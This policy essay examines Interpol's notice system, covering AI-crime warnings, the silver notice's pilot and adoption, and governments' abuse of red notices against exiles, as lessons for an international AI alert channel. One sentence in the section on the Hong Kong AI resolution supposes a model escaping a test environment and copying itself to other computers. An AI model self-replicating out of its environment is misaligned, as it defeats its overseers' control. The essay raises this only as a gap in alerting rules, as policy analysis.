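The purple notice about AI and deepfakes, one of two from Operation HAECHI IV in 2023, is still the clearest public example of an Interpol notice about AI. In 2025 and 2026, Interpol has publicised its work on AI-assisted crime mostly through assessments and projects. In its June 2025 update, it reported that scam centres were using AI to write convincing job advertisements and create false photographs and profiles. Interpol's *Project SynthWave PLUS Expands Global Response to Synthetic Media* describes a project that runs from March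 2026 to February 2027 and gives police tools and expertise for dealing with deepfakes and cloned voices.

In March 2026, Interpol's global fraud assessment found that criminals were using AI agents to plan and carry out entire fraud campaigns, which made fraud 4.5 times more profitable, according to Rediff's *Interpol Warns of Soaring Financial Fraud Fueled by AI* (2026). This finding is too general for a purple notice, which needs a specific method that another force can recognise. A notice could instead describe how a gang clones the voice of a company's finance director and calls the accounts department just before a public holiday.

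Interpol may well have issued notices of that kind, but it publishes an extract of a notice only if the requesting country wants to alert the public or ask for its help. Keeping a notice secret makes sense when it describes a method that other criminals could copy, but it prevents outside researchers from judging how well the notices explain AI to officers without technical training.

### False warnings and false requests for arrest

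A false red notice can put an innocent person in jail, as it did Idris Hasan. A false warning about a thing usually does less damage and is easier to correct. Suppose a government falsely reported that a foreign company's heart medicine was contaminated. Pharmacies might clear their shelves, some patients might miss doses and the company would lose money. But any country with a decent laboratory could test a packet, and sales could then resume. The same lie about a vaccine would be worse, because people who lost confidence in it might never get vaccinated.

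Article 93 also allows an orange notice about a person who is supposedly preparing a particularly serious crime, without requiring a conviction or an arrest warrant. A government could describe an exile as a would-be bomber, and border police would have good reason to stop them. *What Is An INTERPOL Orange Notice And Can It Be Challenged?* (2024), an article by the London law firm Gherson, states that challenges are generally "not applicable" because orange notices are warnings and not accusations. This reasoning is unconvincing when a notice names a person, since the exile would surely experience it as an accusation. A safe channel for AI alerts would keep warnings about systems separate from warnings about the people who build them.

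Orange and purple notices also impose fewer duties on the police who receive them. Police who find someone named in a red notice must report it immediately, whereas those who receive an orange notice choose their own measures, and Article 92 prescribes none for a purple one. This freedom limits the harm of a false warning, because a sceptical government can check it before acting, but it also lets a lazy or overworked government ignore a true one.

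A description of a smuggling technique is of no use to a government that wants to silence a critic. Red Notice Monitor's *Reform on paper* notes that all 11 of the abuses Freedom House recorded for 2025 involved red notices or diffusions. This is only modest reassurance about warnings, because Freedom House was counting repression of people abroad, and a false alarm about a rival's product would not appear in its figures. Interpol's own handbook also describes a country that used green notices against foreign politicians shortly before an election. Governments have evidently noticed that a warning can do political damage. Few have misused notices about things rather than people, but many more might if the target were a competitor's most valuable AI model.

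### Whether warnings change what police do

There is little evidence that warnings change police behaviour, and most of it comes from Interpol. Interpol presented the South African seizure as a result of its alert, but the seizure came before the alert. The scam-centre operations did follow the notices, but Interpol coordinated the operations itself and might have launched them anyway. The press had already covered the centres, and governments had responded to them, before Interpol issued the orange notice.

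There is somewhat better evidence that officials read the warnings and pass them on. Besides the immigration commissioner's statement, the Philippine FDA's *FDA Advisory No.2021-0245* (2021) cited Interpol's warning of 2 December and told the public to take special care when looking for vaccines, medicines and testing kits online. The warning had therefore reached a health regulator outside the police. However, the advisory referred to Interpol's media release, not the notice on the secure network, so the regulator could have learned of the warning from a newspaper.

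The most direct claim of an effect on enforcement concerns Gabon, whose authorities worked with Interpol on a report and a purple notice about traffickers in iboga, a plant that contains the drug ibogaine. Seizures of iboga and ibogaine rose as a result, according to Nyman Gibson Miralis' *Interpol publishes new Spotlight newsletter*, a summary of an Interpol publication. General Serge Ngoma, the head of Gabon's police, partly credited Interpol's help in developing an approach suited to local needs. The notice may have contributed, but several ministries also gave the issue months of attention, which could have raised seizures without the notice.

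The continued growth of scam centres does not prove that the warnings failed either. By June 2025 their captives had come from more than 60 countries, and in 2026 Interpol launched another operation against them, Shadow Storm. The centres might have spread faster if nobody had described the recruiters' method. A successful warning can also go unnoticed, as when a job seeker in Nairobi hears about the centres and decides not to go.

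Red notices are easier to evaluate because an arrest leaves a record. Interpol could learn as much about its warnings by asking every bureau, a month after each orange notice, which agencies received it and what they did. Bureaus must already send back any information that would help a notice achieve its purpose, so answering these two questions would add little work.

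## The silver notice: how member states add a new kind of alert

Interpol could use existing notice colours to warn its members about scam centres and fake vaccines, but a new colour needs their agreement. On 30 November 2026, the first day of their session in Hong Kong, members voted unanimously to make the silver notice permanent. The notice helps police find money and property that suspects keep abroad, and INTERPOL (2026) called it the first new colour in over 20 years. Its history suggests roughly how long rival governments need to agree on a new kind of alert.

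### From Kigali to Hong Kong

In 2013 the General Assembly set up a working group on finding and seizing criminal assets across borders. The group proposed a new notice. Members accepted the idea at Kigali, Rwanda, in November 2015, in INTERPOL's *Pilot project concerning a new category of notice* (2015). They chose the notice's name and approved draft rules for a trial. They had obtained an opinion from the files commission, which would hear any complaints.

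No trial followed. The General Secretariat was to develop and test the notice only "if appropriate budget is available", which suggests money was the main obstacle. Peters & Peters' *Silver Notices revisited* (2022) describes the idea as dormant until 2022, when Interpol opened a centre for financial crime and corruption. Later that year, in New Delhi, the members asked a new expert group to reconsider the silver notice. The Italian and Australian police publicly supported this.

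In Vienna a year later, the members approved a pilot of up to two years in INTERPOL's *Outcomes of the Expert Working Group on Asset Tracing and Recovery* (2023). They left the details to the experts and the Executive Committee. (Interpol has since dated the approval to its 2024 session in Glasgow, but the Vienna resolution is clear.)

Interpol published the first silver notice on 10 January 2025, at Italy's request, about the assets of a senior mafia figure. INTERPOL (2025) listed 52 countries and territories that could request notices during the pilot, though notices went to all 196 members. The list included China, the United States, and both Russia and Ukraine, which were at war with each other.

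In November 2025 the members reviewed the pilot's first results in Marrakesh and passed INTERPOL's *Silver Notice and Silver Diffusion Pilot* (2025) by 127 votes to none, with four abstentions. The resolution let the Executive Committee change the pilot's conditions and asked for complete results to be reported a year later. The vote in Hong Kong came about a month before the pilot's two years would have run out in January 2027.

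The silver notice therefore took 11 years to go from the Kigali decision to permanent status, or 13 counting from the first working group. Nothing seems to have happened for about seven of those years. Once members revived the idea, they needed roughly four years, and the trial took up nearly half of that. Even this faster pace would be far too slow for an AI danger discovered this week. Anyone who wants an AI alert would have to design it before it is needed, or fit the first warnings into existing categories such as the orange notice.

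### What a silver notice can and cannot do

INTERPOL's *Legal Framework Governing the 2025 Silver Notice/Silver Diffusion Pilot* lists four permitted purposes: locating assets, identifying them, obtaining information about them, or monitoring them discreetly. The assets can be houses, bank accounts, companies, cars or cryptocurrency.

Suppose a Portuguese official is under investigation for stealing road-building funds, and Portuguese police think he has bought property in South America. A Portuguese court must first order his assets frozen or confiscated. The national bureau in Lisbon then sends Interpol a summary of the case that refers to the court's decision and explains how the assets are connected to the crime. If the request passes review, police in every member country receive it. An officer in Uruguay searches the land registry and finds a flat in the official's name.

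Uruguay must immediately notify Portugal and the General Secretariat, within the limits of its own law, and explain which procedure Portugal should use next. The notice doesn't give anyone the power to freeze or seize anything, so Portugal then makes a formal request, and the Uruguayan authorities decide whether to freeze the flat. Interpol helps with the paperwork.

The formal route predates the silver notice, but it is slow and works best when a country already knows where to look. British authorities recovered £243.3 million in the 2023–24 financial year, but only £5.8 million of that came through international cooperation, according to Macfarlanes' *Interpol Launches Silver Notices And Framework Targeting The Proceeds Of Crime* (2025). The Basel Institute on Governance's *Interpol's Silver Notice* (2025) welcomed the new notice because it considered detecting illicit money one of the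 weakest parts of asset recovery.

### What the pilot found

By the Marrakesh session, Interpol had circulated 133 silver notices and 35 silver diffusions for 39 countries, according to INTERPOL's *Together Against Crime* (2025). Red Notice Monitor learned at a press briefing that Interpol knew of some 1,800 replies, an average of more than ten per request, including those that reported finding nothing. Countries also sent replies directly to each other that Interpol did not see.

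By its end, the pilot had produced more than 300 notices and diffusions, concerning assets worth $2.5 billion, according to Media OutReach Newswire. Leung reports that police had traced or identified more than $55 million, or about 2 per cent of that sum. This is a modest start, although some investigations were only months old. Locating assets is also only an early step towards returning them to the victims.

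Gherson's *Critical developments in INTERPOL's Silver Notice* (2026) emphasizes the 30 billion euros of financial harm connected with the first 168 requests. This figure is an estimate of the damage in the underlying cases, but Gherson treats it as the value of assets that countries might recover. Much of that money may have been spent or lost years ago.

The individual cases are more persuasive. INTERPOL's *IMPACT|Silver Notice* reports that the first notice led to assets worth more than $1.7 million in Brazil, including cash, real estate and cattle. In another case, a European country was looking for over $18 million in public funds allegedly taken by a former official. Australian police located more than a quarter of it in less than a month. The European investigators probably wouldn't have found the money so quickly by writing to one country at a time, unless they already suspected Australia.

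Gherson also credits a silver notice with the first criminal charges, against eight people in an Indian cryptocurrency case. India requested the notice in May 2025 and the charges came by June, so its investigators probably already had most of their evidence.

### The critics and the pilot's conditions

Lawyers who had spent years fighting red notices expected the silver notice to cause similar trouble. Macfarlanes argued that it might be even easier to abuse, because fraud allegations are harder for Interpol to check than murder allegations. Niblock and Smyth (2025), in *Silver bullet or Trojan Horse?*, pointed out that the pilot included Venezuela, which ranked last of 142 countries in a 2023 rule-of-law index. They also warned that some authorities treat any Interpol notice as a sign of international concern and might freeze assets under their own law, even though the notice is not a request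 to do so.

After the Hong Kong vote, Ben Keith told Tatlow that the silver notice "has fewer checks than a Red Notice" and is "easier to get and harder to remove". On paper, though, the pilot's rules were stricter in several respects.

| Condition | Red notice | Silver notice in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Action requested | Find and detain a person, or restrict their movement | Find or monitor assets |
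| Maximum penalty for the offence | At least two years, if the person is awaiting trial | At least four years |
| Judicial basis | An arrest warrant or equivalent decision | A decision freezing or confiscating the person's assets |
| Review of diffusions | After recipients have received them | Before recipients receive them |
| Total number allowed | No fixed limit | 500 notices and diffusions combined |
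| Public extracts | Some | None |

The early review of diffusions is the biggest improvement, because officers can act on a request only after the task force has seen it. According to Red Notice Monitor, the task force checks whether the request contains enough information for other countries to act, complies with Interpol's general rules, and meets the pilot's own conditions.

The cap also helped, because Interpol divided the 500 requests equally and each of the original participants had only nine or ten. A government could still use one against a critic, but it could not make many such requests. Participants made far fewer than 500 requests in total, which suggests that the cap was more of a reassurance than a constraint for most of them.

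Other safeguards were weaker than they looked. The court decision had to come from the requesting country, so it offered little protection if that country's judges followed government orders. The rules required a criminal investigation but no conviction, and set no minimum value for the assets. Macfarlanes thought the safeguards mostly repeated what Interpol already required.

Keith is more convincing about the consequences of a bad notice. Suppose a government obtains a freezing order against an exiled publisher and Interpol circulates a silver notice. Police abroad ask the publisher's bank about her accounts, and the bank closes them because it considers her too risky a customer. She can no longer pay her staff, even though Interpol has frozen nothing. Gherson estimates that a challenge before the files commission takes six months to two years.

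Secrecy makes this worse. Keeping silver notices off Interpol's public website protects the publisher's reputation and stops a real money launderer from moving the cash, but it also means the publisher may learn of the notice only when her card stops working. Someone arrested on a red notice at least knows there is something to challenge.

### After the pilot

Participation had begun to widen before the pilot ended, and by September 2026 it had grown to 82 countries, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *New Interpol tool helps police find hidden wealth*. Keith describes the permanent notice as extending worldwide, so governments outside the original group, such as Turkey's, could presumably request one as well.

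Several of the limits applied expressly to the pilot, including the cap of 500 and, more importantly, the restriction to "non-coercive measures". A permanent silver notice could in principle be used to ask police to freeze an account for a few days while the formal request arrives. That would be useful against a fraudster who can move cryptocurrency in minutes, but much more dangerous for the publisher. Neither Leung's report of the vote nor the summary from Media OutReach Newswire explains which conditions survived.

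In 2015, the members planned to approve final legal provisions after the trial and add them to Interpol's rules. This procedure is sensible, but outsiders need to see the evidence behind it. Red Notice Monitor complained that the 2025 report on the pilot was not public. Interpol's account of the pilot's successes gives the number of responses and dollar amounts but omits how many requests the task force refused, the figure that would best show whether governments had tried to misuse the notice.

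### Why rivals could agree

Lucas Philippe, INTERPOL's president, said in remarks reported by the Chinese newspaper Legal Daily that one member proposed the silver notice, a strict pilot followed, and the Assembly debated the notice fully before making it permanent. The member was evidently Italy, since an Italian colonel, Francesco Maione, chaired the expert group and La Milano reports that the pilot began on Italian initiative. It probably helped that Italy has a well-known mafia problem and no obvious quarrel with most other members.

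The design also required governments to give up very little. Joining the pilot was optional, and a country that received a request kept control of any assets it found. Burundi had the same allowance as the United States, so no large country could dominate the pilot. A government with doubts could let the pilot go ahead because making it permanent would require another vote.

Nearly every government also wants to trace somebody's assets, so it can benefit from sending silver notices. An AI alert, like a purple notice, would not bring its sender that kind of benefit. The members' agreement on the silver notice is good evidence for starting small, with equal allowances and an expiry date, but it doesn't show that rivals would be as willing to report their own AI accidents.

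In an AI channel, an allowance could discourage a government from sending frequent false alarms about a competitor, but it could also lead an official to withhold a true warning because the country had used its last alert. The allowance would therefore have to apply to less urgent messages, such as requests for other countries to investigate a company.

### The Hong Kong resolution on AI-enabled crime

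On the last day of the session, the members endorsed the revised quality standards for national bureaus and passed a resolution on crime and terrorism that use AI. The vote on the resolution was 106 to one, according to *Interpol warns AI fuels scams, terror as members back new resolution* (Adam, 2026), an article on a small Hong Kong news site. So about 50 of the countries at the session abstained or did not vote.

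Xinhua reports that the resolution members agreed at the Interpol session recommends that they cooperate more closely and use Interpol's support to improve the technical skills and organisation of their police units. It also recommends that they share more intelligence and work with technology companies and AI developers to detect and fight these crimes. Developers may be the most useful addition, because a company might notice a gang using its model to write scam messages before any victim goes to the police. But a country that ignores these recommendations apparently faces no penalty.

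Interpol officials gave examples at a press conference that day. Neal Jetton, the director of cybercrime, said that AI makes fraud easier and can find weaknesses in networks so fast that defenders have very little time to fix them. María del Carmen Muñoz González, the director of counter-terrorism, described an operation in which 11 countries used AI to sort more than 100,000 images. They narrowed these to 6,000, identified 126 suspects, and uncovered a group planning to attack a school in Southeast Asia.

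All of this concerns people who use AI to commit crimes, or police who use it to catch them. But if a company's model breaks out of a test environment and copies itself to other computers without anyone intending it, there may be no criminal for the police to pursue. Nothing in Xinhua's account suggests that the resolution covers such an accident, or a dangerous capability that a laboratory discovers before anyone has misused it.

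Some cases would fall in between. Jetton's concern about software flaws applies whether a criminal or a careful researcher finds the flaw first. Police could reasonably use the resolution to share a warning once a gang had started to exploit the flaw. It would be harder to justify an alert from the researcher's government a week earlier, when the warning would do the most good.

### Interpol's rules for its own AI

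Interpol had already adopted rules for its own use of AI. On 17 December 2025, its Committee on the Processing of Data adopted provisions on processing police data with AI, along with a definition of AI systems. A scholar at the Politecnico di Torino who advised Interpol on the work calls the provisions "principle-based" and says the amendment to the data rules took more than a year. The scholar had to combine legal expertise with concerns from representatives of various countries.

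The rules came weeks after INTERPOL announced its own AI tools, Nexus and AVA. General principles are less likely to become outdated than a list of approved programs, but they leave more to the judgement of the staff who apply them.

These provisions concern how Interpol handles information and would not by themselves oblige anyone to report a dangerous AI system. Interpol's definition of an AI system might be more useful to an AI channel, whose members would have to agree on a definition before they could agree on which incidents to report. Interpol has at least settled on one after hearing from police in different countries.

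## Russia: repeated requests against exiles and critics

Most of Interpol's safeguards deal with one request at a time, and a government can ask again after a refusal. Russia did so for at least six years in its pursuit of Bill Browder, a US-born British financier whose firm, Hermitage Capital, was once among the largest investors in the Russian stock market.

Browder's lawyer, Sergei Magnitsky, died in Russian custody in 2009 after exposing what Browder describes as a massive government corruption scheme. Browder, who says the state murdered Magnitsky, campaigned for the Magnitsky Act, a 2012 US law that imposes sanctions on Russian officials. Russia then tried both men, although Magnitsky was dead and Browder was abroad. In July 2013 the court sentenced Browder to nine years in prison.

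### The Browder requests

The earlier dates below come mainly from INTERPOL (2013) and from Browder's evidence to a US congressional commission, *William Browder Written Testimony* (2016). The later dates come from two articles by Ted Bromund, then at the Heritage Foundation: *Why Was Bill Browder Arrested In Spain?* (2018) and *Russia Requests Interpol Action on Bill Browder, for Seventh Time* (2019).

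| Date | What Russia wanted | Charge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2013 | A blue notice, for information about him | Illegally acquiring Gazprom shares | The files commission found the case predominantly political; Interpol deleted the data |
| July 2013 | Arrest and extradition | "Qualified swindling", a kind of fraud | Interpol deleted the request the same day, citing its earlier decision |
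| Spring 2014 | A red notice | Unclear | The files commission refused in January 2015 |
| April 2016 | A red notice | Modified charges | Interpol published no notice |
| October 2017 | A diffusion asking for his arrest | Apparently tax evasion | Interpol deleted it after nine days for breaking its rules |
| April 2019 | Permission to send a diffusion | Unclear | Refused, by Browder's later account |

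The Gazprom charge concerned shares that Browder bought from 2001 to 2004, when Russia restricted foreign ownership of the state gas company. The source is *INTERPOL REBUFFS RUSSIA ON HUNT FOR BRITON, A KREMLIN CRITIC*, a press report on the campaign website Russian Untouchables.

Interpol answered quickly in July 2013 because it decided that the May ruling already covered the fraud charge, so it did not examine the charge afresh. Relying on an earlier ruling is probably the best defence against a repeated request, but somebody has to recognise the old case under its new charge. That was easy when newspapers were following the case. Russia's Interior Ministry demanded an explanation, according to The Moscow Times' *Interpol Asked to Explain Refusal to Track Down Browder* (2013).

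Russia also tried to persuade Interpol. According to Browder, Russian prosecutors sent a delegation to Lyon that autumn, and President Vladimir Putin invited Ronald Noble, Interpol's Secretary General, to his country house to discuss the case.

In 2017 Russia switched to diffusions, which it could send without prior review. In April 2019, however, Russia asked Interpol's files commission to approve a diffusion in advance. Interpol would probably have deleted an unapproved one within days. Bromund, who had not seen this tactic before, thought Russia wanted both the looser format of a diffusion and some protection against its deletion.

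The number of requests Russia has made against Browder is uncertain. Quartz's *Russia's latest attempt to arrest Bill Browder shows how autocracies abuse Interpol* reports two diffusions in 2017, and when Browder was arrested in Madrid the next year, he at first thought it meant another request. In the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), he told British MPs that there had been eight requests and that Interpol had ultimately rejected them all.

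### What happened at borders

Interpol's refusals did not fully protect Browder from the effects of Russia's requests. After Russia sent its diffusion on 17 October 2017, automatic systems cancelled his clearance to enter the United States without a visa. The Department of Homeland Security said that an officer manually restored it on 18 October, according to VOA (2017). Browder announced on 23 October that he had checked in for a flight. Interpol deleted the diffusion on 26 October, eight days after the officer restored his clearance. BloombergQuint's *Interpol Blocks Russia Request to Arrest Hermitage's Browder* (2017) quotes Interpol as saying that it had informed all its members of the deletion.

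On 30 May 2018 Browder was in Madrid to give a Spanish prosecutor evidence about Russian money laundering. As he left his hotel room, two uniformed officers asked for his identification and arrested him. When he asked why, they answered "INTERPOL—Russia". He tweeted about the arrest on the way to the police station. The police released him a few hours later.

Interpol denied any part in Browder's detention. Fortune (2018) quotes its statement that there had never been a red notice for him and that he was "not wanted via Interpol channels". According to the Daily Herald, the Spanish police said they had held him only until Spain's Interpol bureau established that a Russian warrant for tax evasion was invalid. A police spokesperson blamed Interpol for failing to delete an expired warrant.

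Bromund found this explanation implausible. A diffusion normally stays valid for five years, so the one from October would not have expired, and Interpol cannot delete a warrant from a Spanish database. He thought it more likely that Spain had kept a warrant based on that diffusion after Interpol cancelled it. His explanation fits the known facts best, but Browder told the MPs that nobody really knew whose fault it was, because outsiders cannot inspect Interpol's systems.

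Browder had money, lawyers and a large following to help him resist, and he thought most people in his position would have spent months in jail. Eugene Lavrenchuk, a Ukrainian opera and theatre director, fared worse. Italian police detained him in Naples in December 2021 because of a Russian diffusion. Russia accused him of fraud at a Moscow theatre he had once run. Lavrenchuk, who had openly called Putin a criminal, spent 35 days in jail and two months under house arrest. Interpol eventually judged the case political and removed his name.

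### How a refused request returns

After the files commission rules on a request, a government can change the request and send it again. The ECBA describes new requests that contain different allegations, use variations of the person's name or target the person's relatives. It suggests software that would link such requests to earlier disputes and refer them to the commission before other countries receive them.

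This would help with notices, but a government can also bypass them. *The Channel INTERPOL Has Chosen Not to Watch* (Charlie Magri and Bromund, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes a hypothetical dissident whose red notice Interpol has just refused. The next day, the same government can send other bureaus a direct message asking them to find or arrest the dissident on the same facts. Under the recent limits on access to such messages, Interpol's reviewers would probably never see it.

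Governments can even use Interpol's file of stolen cars, instead of a notice, against their critics. In August 2024, police arrested Veronika Tsepkalo, a Belarusian opposition activist, as she was driving from Albania to Greece, because Belarus had reported her car as stolen. A border officer who gets a match on a number plate has no particular reason to consider the driver's politics. Interpol later removed 83 Belarusian vehicles from the file.

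An AI channel would have the same problem if a government reported a rival's model for cyberattacks in March and for biological risks in June. Reviewers would need to keep a file on each alert and another on each company or system concerned, with every earlier claim about it. A new claim might be true even if an earlier one was refused, so reviewers should examine it more closely rather than reject it automatically.

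### The leaked files

On 26 January 2026 the French investigative outlet Disclose and the BBC World Service began publishing reports based on thousands of internal Interpol documents supplied by a whistleblower. Disclose's *Interpol Files* (2026) calls the leak unprecedented in Interpol's history. The documents included confidential reports, correspondence between national bureaus, and tables showing how many notices each country had in circulation.

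Russia had 4,817 valid red notices in September 2024, more than any other member, according to Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol*. It also had 5,240 diffusions seeking arrests. JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* (2026) reports that Peru came second with 4,457 red notices and Tajikistan third with 3,493. China was seventh and Turkey ninth. Interpol does not publish these country totals.

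Complaints are better evidence of abuse than a large total, since a big country will have many genuine fugitives. In 2024 the files commission reviewed 194 cases linked to Russia and found that close to half broke Interpol's rules.

Across all countries, the commission removed the files of at least 322 people in 2024, according to Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world's most repressive regimes*. If the two figures count the same kind of decision, Russia accounted for nearly 30 per cent of the successful complaints but less than 6 per cent of the roughly 86,000 red notices in circulation. Part of the gap may arise because Russian exiles are more likely than others to know about the commission and have a lawyer.

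Over the past decade, the commission received more complaints about Russia than about any other country, roughly three times as many as about Turkey, which came second. Red Notice Monitor reports that Interpol eventually overturned hundreds of Russian requests, but that most still pass the initial checks. Amnesty International's *Misuse of Interpol Red Notices to Target Dissidents a Grave Institutional Failure* (2026) notes that Russia also had the most cases overturned.

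Turkey's record may not be much better than Russia's in proportion to the number of requests it makes. An internal memo from January 2025 called Turkey's requests a continuing "challenge" and said they failed at a higher rate than those of most countries. Yet Disclose found that Interpol had imposed no special measures on Turkey, so it is unclear what rule Interpol uses to decide which countries to supervise.

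Individual cases show how a persistent government uses several channels. Igor Pestrikov was a major shareholder in a Russian company that produced magnesium and rare earths. He fled after Russian authorities accused him in June 2022 of helping to misappropriate funds, and Russia sent a diffusion for his arrest. Pestrikov could not leave France for nearly two years. JURIST reports that his bank accounts were frozen and he could not rent a flat. When the commission removed his case in April 2024, it called Russia's information "formulaic" and the file mostly political.

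In other cases Russia used direct messages. In February 2023 the Moscow bureau asked its German and Armenian counterparts to search their immigration and criminal registers for Armen Aramyan. It did not mention that he was an exiled journalist who had founded a student magazine and covered protests in support of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The German federal police declined to comment. At Moscow's request, the Turkish bureau provided detailed information about Lyubov Sobol, an ally of Navalny, and Gleb Karakulov, a defector from Putin's security service.

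Interpol did stop some flagrant requests. It blocked 14 from Russia between January and April 2024. Seven of them targeted judges and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Putin a year earlier.

Disclose later used the files to report on corruption in the review system. It alleged that a network involving a former chair of the files commission and Moldova's national bureau had arranged the removal of red notices against at least 28 suspected criminals. The ECBA says the former chair has been arrested, but stresses the presumption of innocence. Stricter reviewers may be harder for governments to fool, but there is also more reason to bribe them.

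Interpol told the BBC that some of the accusations were based on misunderstandings of how its system works or contained factual errors, according to JURIST. Its press office gave Disclose the total number of red notices but did not answer questions about Russia. Interpol could fairly argue that the leak overrepresents failures, because complaints and internal warnings are where failures appear.

### Extra checks after the invasion of Ukraine

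On 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Interpol announced that its Moscow bureau could no longer send diffusions directly to other members. It had to submit each one to the General Secretariat, which would pass it on only if it complied with the rules. INTERPOL's *Ukraine* (2022) explains that the change was meant to stop Russia from using the network to target people in connection with the war. Ukraine's bureau had disconnected from the network and could no longer monitor messages itself.

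Browder had proposed something similar in 2016. He wanted Interpol to process honest countries' notices at once and to presume that notices from known abusers were wrong until an independent panel had checked them. Interpol's measures at first applied only to Russia's diffusions, and its own staff checked them. Three months later, according to Disclose, Interpol extended the measures to messages from Russian police officers.

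These checks would have stopped the 2017 Browder diffusion from reaching American border systems before anyone in Lyon had read it. They worked less well for less famous people. Russia accused Pestrikov after the new procedure had begun, so the General Secretariat presumably approved the diffusion that the files commission later rejected. The questions about Aramyan also reached other bureaus after Interpol extended the measures to messages. The staff either missed them or checked messages only after delivery.

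A January 2025 memo described "flagrant violations" by Moscow, which was still sending messages about critics of the Russian government and the war, and about people for whom Interpol had already rejected notices or diffusions. That same month, Vitalii Kasap, who headed international cooperation at Ukraine's national police, said the restrictions were still in force, according to Media Center Ukraine (2025). In April 2025, Russia was one of six countries under special measures.

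The BBC reported that Interpol quietly dropped some of the restrictions on Russia later in 2025. Disclose calls the change an easing in one article and a lifting in another. It was probably partial. In its resolution *Fighting back against transnational repression* (25 June 2026), the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe said that Interpol's Executive Committee had "partially lifted" the measures. Magri told Tatlow in December 2026 that even specialist lawyers were unsure of their status.

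The risk to exiles depends on which of the measures has ended. If Moscow can again send diffusions directly, a police force abroad could receive one for an exile before Interpol's lawyers have seen it. If Interpol has only stopped reading routine messages, the risk is smaller, though Aramyan's case shows it would not be trivial. The parliamentarians wanted such measures to stay until an independent party had verified a sustained improvement. The January 2025 memo suggests that Russia would not have met that condition.

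In July 2026 another body of parliamentarians, the assembly of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, called for Interpol to publish figures for each country and to inform the people named in notices. IHR Advisors (2026), a legal consultancy that represents such people, reports that one judge of the International Criminal Court learned only through third parties that Russia had probably issued a notice against him. The judge now has to think hard about every trip abroad, and a refusal by Interpol would do little to change that if it were kept secret from him.

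### Whether to suspend Russia

Four days before Interpol announced its checks, Britain's home secretary, Priti Patel, said that she and her counterparts in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had asked the organization to suspend Russia, according to The Kyiv Independent's *UK continues to lead effort to suspend Russia from Interpol* (2022). Amnesty International said after the leak that Interpol must be willing to suspend states that misuse its processes.

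Interpol replied in 2022 that its constitution contains no provision for suspending or excluding a member. The critics point to the data rules, which let the General Secretariat suspend a bureau's rights for up to three months on its own authority. Both are right about the text, so Interpol has no constitutional power to expel Russia from the General Assembly, but it could stop the Moscow bureau from using some or all of the network.

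Bromund argued in 2019 for suspending Russia for three months as a deterrent. Without a suspension, Russia could produce abusive requests faster than its opponents could contest them. An official in Moscow might write another request for Browder in an afternoon, while Browder had to hire lawyers and Interpol had to review the file again. Bruno Min of Fair Trials told the British MPs in 2020 that the task force had only two to three dozen people for some 13,000 new red notice requests and 50,000 diffusions a year.

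Interpol prefers to describe its measures as help for bureaus that need to improve, and there is some evidence for this approach. Magri, Bromund and Grossman (2026), in *Corrective Measures and the Problem of Transparency at INTERPOL*, cite an Interpol official's account of an unnamed bureau where 30 to 40 per cent of notices broke the rules, often because they targeted activists and critics. Supervision reportedly brought the rate to zero within two years. But Magri and colleagues object that supervision assumes a government breaks the rules by mistake. It is hard to believe that Moscow still misunderstood Interpol's position on Browder by 2019.

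The best argument against cutting Russia off completely is that its police also do ordinary police work. Valery Kalachev, the head of Interpol's Moscow bureau, told the newspaper Izvestia in September 2026 about the extradition of organisers of Finiko, a pyramid scheme, and about work against crimes involving children. Kalachev has an obvious interest in presenting the bureau this way, but Russian police did make two arrests in Operation Narsil, which targeted child abuse websites. Interpol said in 2022 that police leaders around the world had asked it to keep Russia connected.

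Some of Interpol's other arguments are weaker. It pointed out that members had made nearly 60,000 checks against Russian data in the first ten weeks of 2022, but did not say how many produced a match. By Interpol's own figures, police check its databases that many times in under seven minutes. It also argued that it must keep communication open as long as the network can help rescue even one abused child. Taken literally, this would rule out suspending any country, even one whose requests had put many exiles in jail.

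Suspending Russia completely would make it harder for other countries to catch criminals. If Interpol removed Russian records, a thief could use a stolen Russian passport in Istanbul without triggering an alert. If it blocked Russia from searching its databases, a murderer wanted by Brazil could enter Moscow more easily. Suspending only Russia's right to request arrests would avoid both problems, although some genuine Russian fugitives would stay free. Russia could also still send messages directly to other countries, so Interpol would have to check those messages before delivery or stop Russia from using them to ask about people whose cases Interpol had already rejected.

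An AI channel could build this separation into its rules from the start. A government that repeatedly sent false alarms could lose the right to broadcast alerts without review, but it would still receive everyone else's and could submit its own for review. Cutting it off entirely would be dangerous for the other members too, because its laboratories might be the first to have a real accident.

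## China, Turkey and Bahrain: withdrawn notices and cancelled passports

A government that gets a bad red notice past Interpol's reviewers may need it to stand for only a few days. Interpol withdrew its notices against the footballer Hakeem al-Araibi and the computer engineer Idris Hasan within a month of their arrests, but al-Araibi spent another ten weeks in prison in Thailand and Hasan another three and a half years in prison in Morocco.

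### Hakeem al-Araibi in Bangkok

Al-Araibi fled Bahrain in 2014, and Australia granted him refugee status in 2017. A Bahraini court had sentenced him in his absence to ten years in prison for an arson attack on a police station, though he says he was playing in a televised match when the attack happened. In November 2018 he and his wife flew to Thailand for their honeymoon.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
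| 8 November 2018 | Thailand grants al-Araibi a visa, and Bahrain obtains its red notice the same day |
| 22 November | Australian border staff copy the notice to a national alert list but fail to email the national bureau about his protection visa |
| 27 November | He leaves Melbourne, and Thai police arrest him on arrival in Bangkok |
| 28 November | Immigration officials email two police officers about him, but both are off duty for several days |
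| About 30 November | Interpol withdraws the notice |
| 11 February 2019 | Bahrain drops its extradition request, and he flies home |

Most of these dates come from the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Unclassified report into the circumstances leading up to Mr al-Araibi's detention*. The visa date comes from the news site Crikey, and the date of his release comes from Amnesty International's *Thailand*. The Home Affairs report suggests that Bahrain may already have known about the trip when it obtained the notice.

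Interpol's refugee policy should have prevented the notice. Interpol says it would not have published it if it had known that al-Araibi was a refugee, according to SBS's *Estimates Hakeem Al-Araibi*. The Australian police say they had no access to the visa records that would have shown this. In a letter described in SBS News' *Australia knew Hakeem Al-Araibi Interpol red notice was invalid, watchdog claims*, Fair Trials accused the police of knowing about the refugee policy. Both accounts can be true, since the police may have known the policy without knowing that al-Araibi was a refugee. Australia had given him asylum from Bahrain, but its police helped Bahrain catch him by alerting Thailand to his arrival. The review implies that they told Bahrain too.

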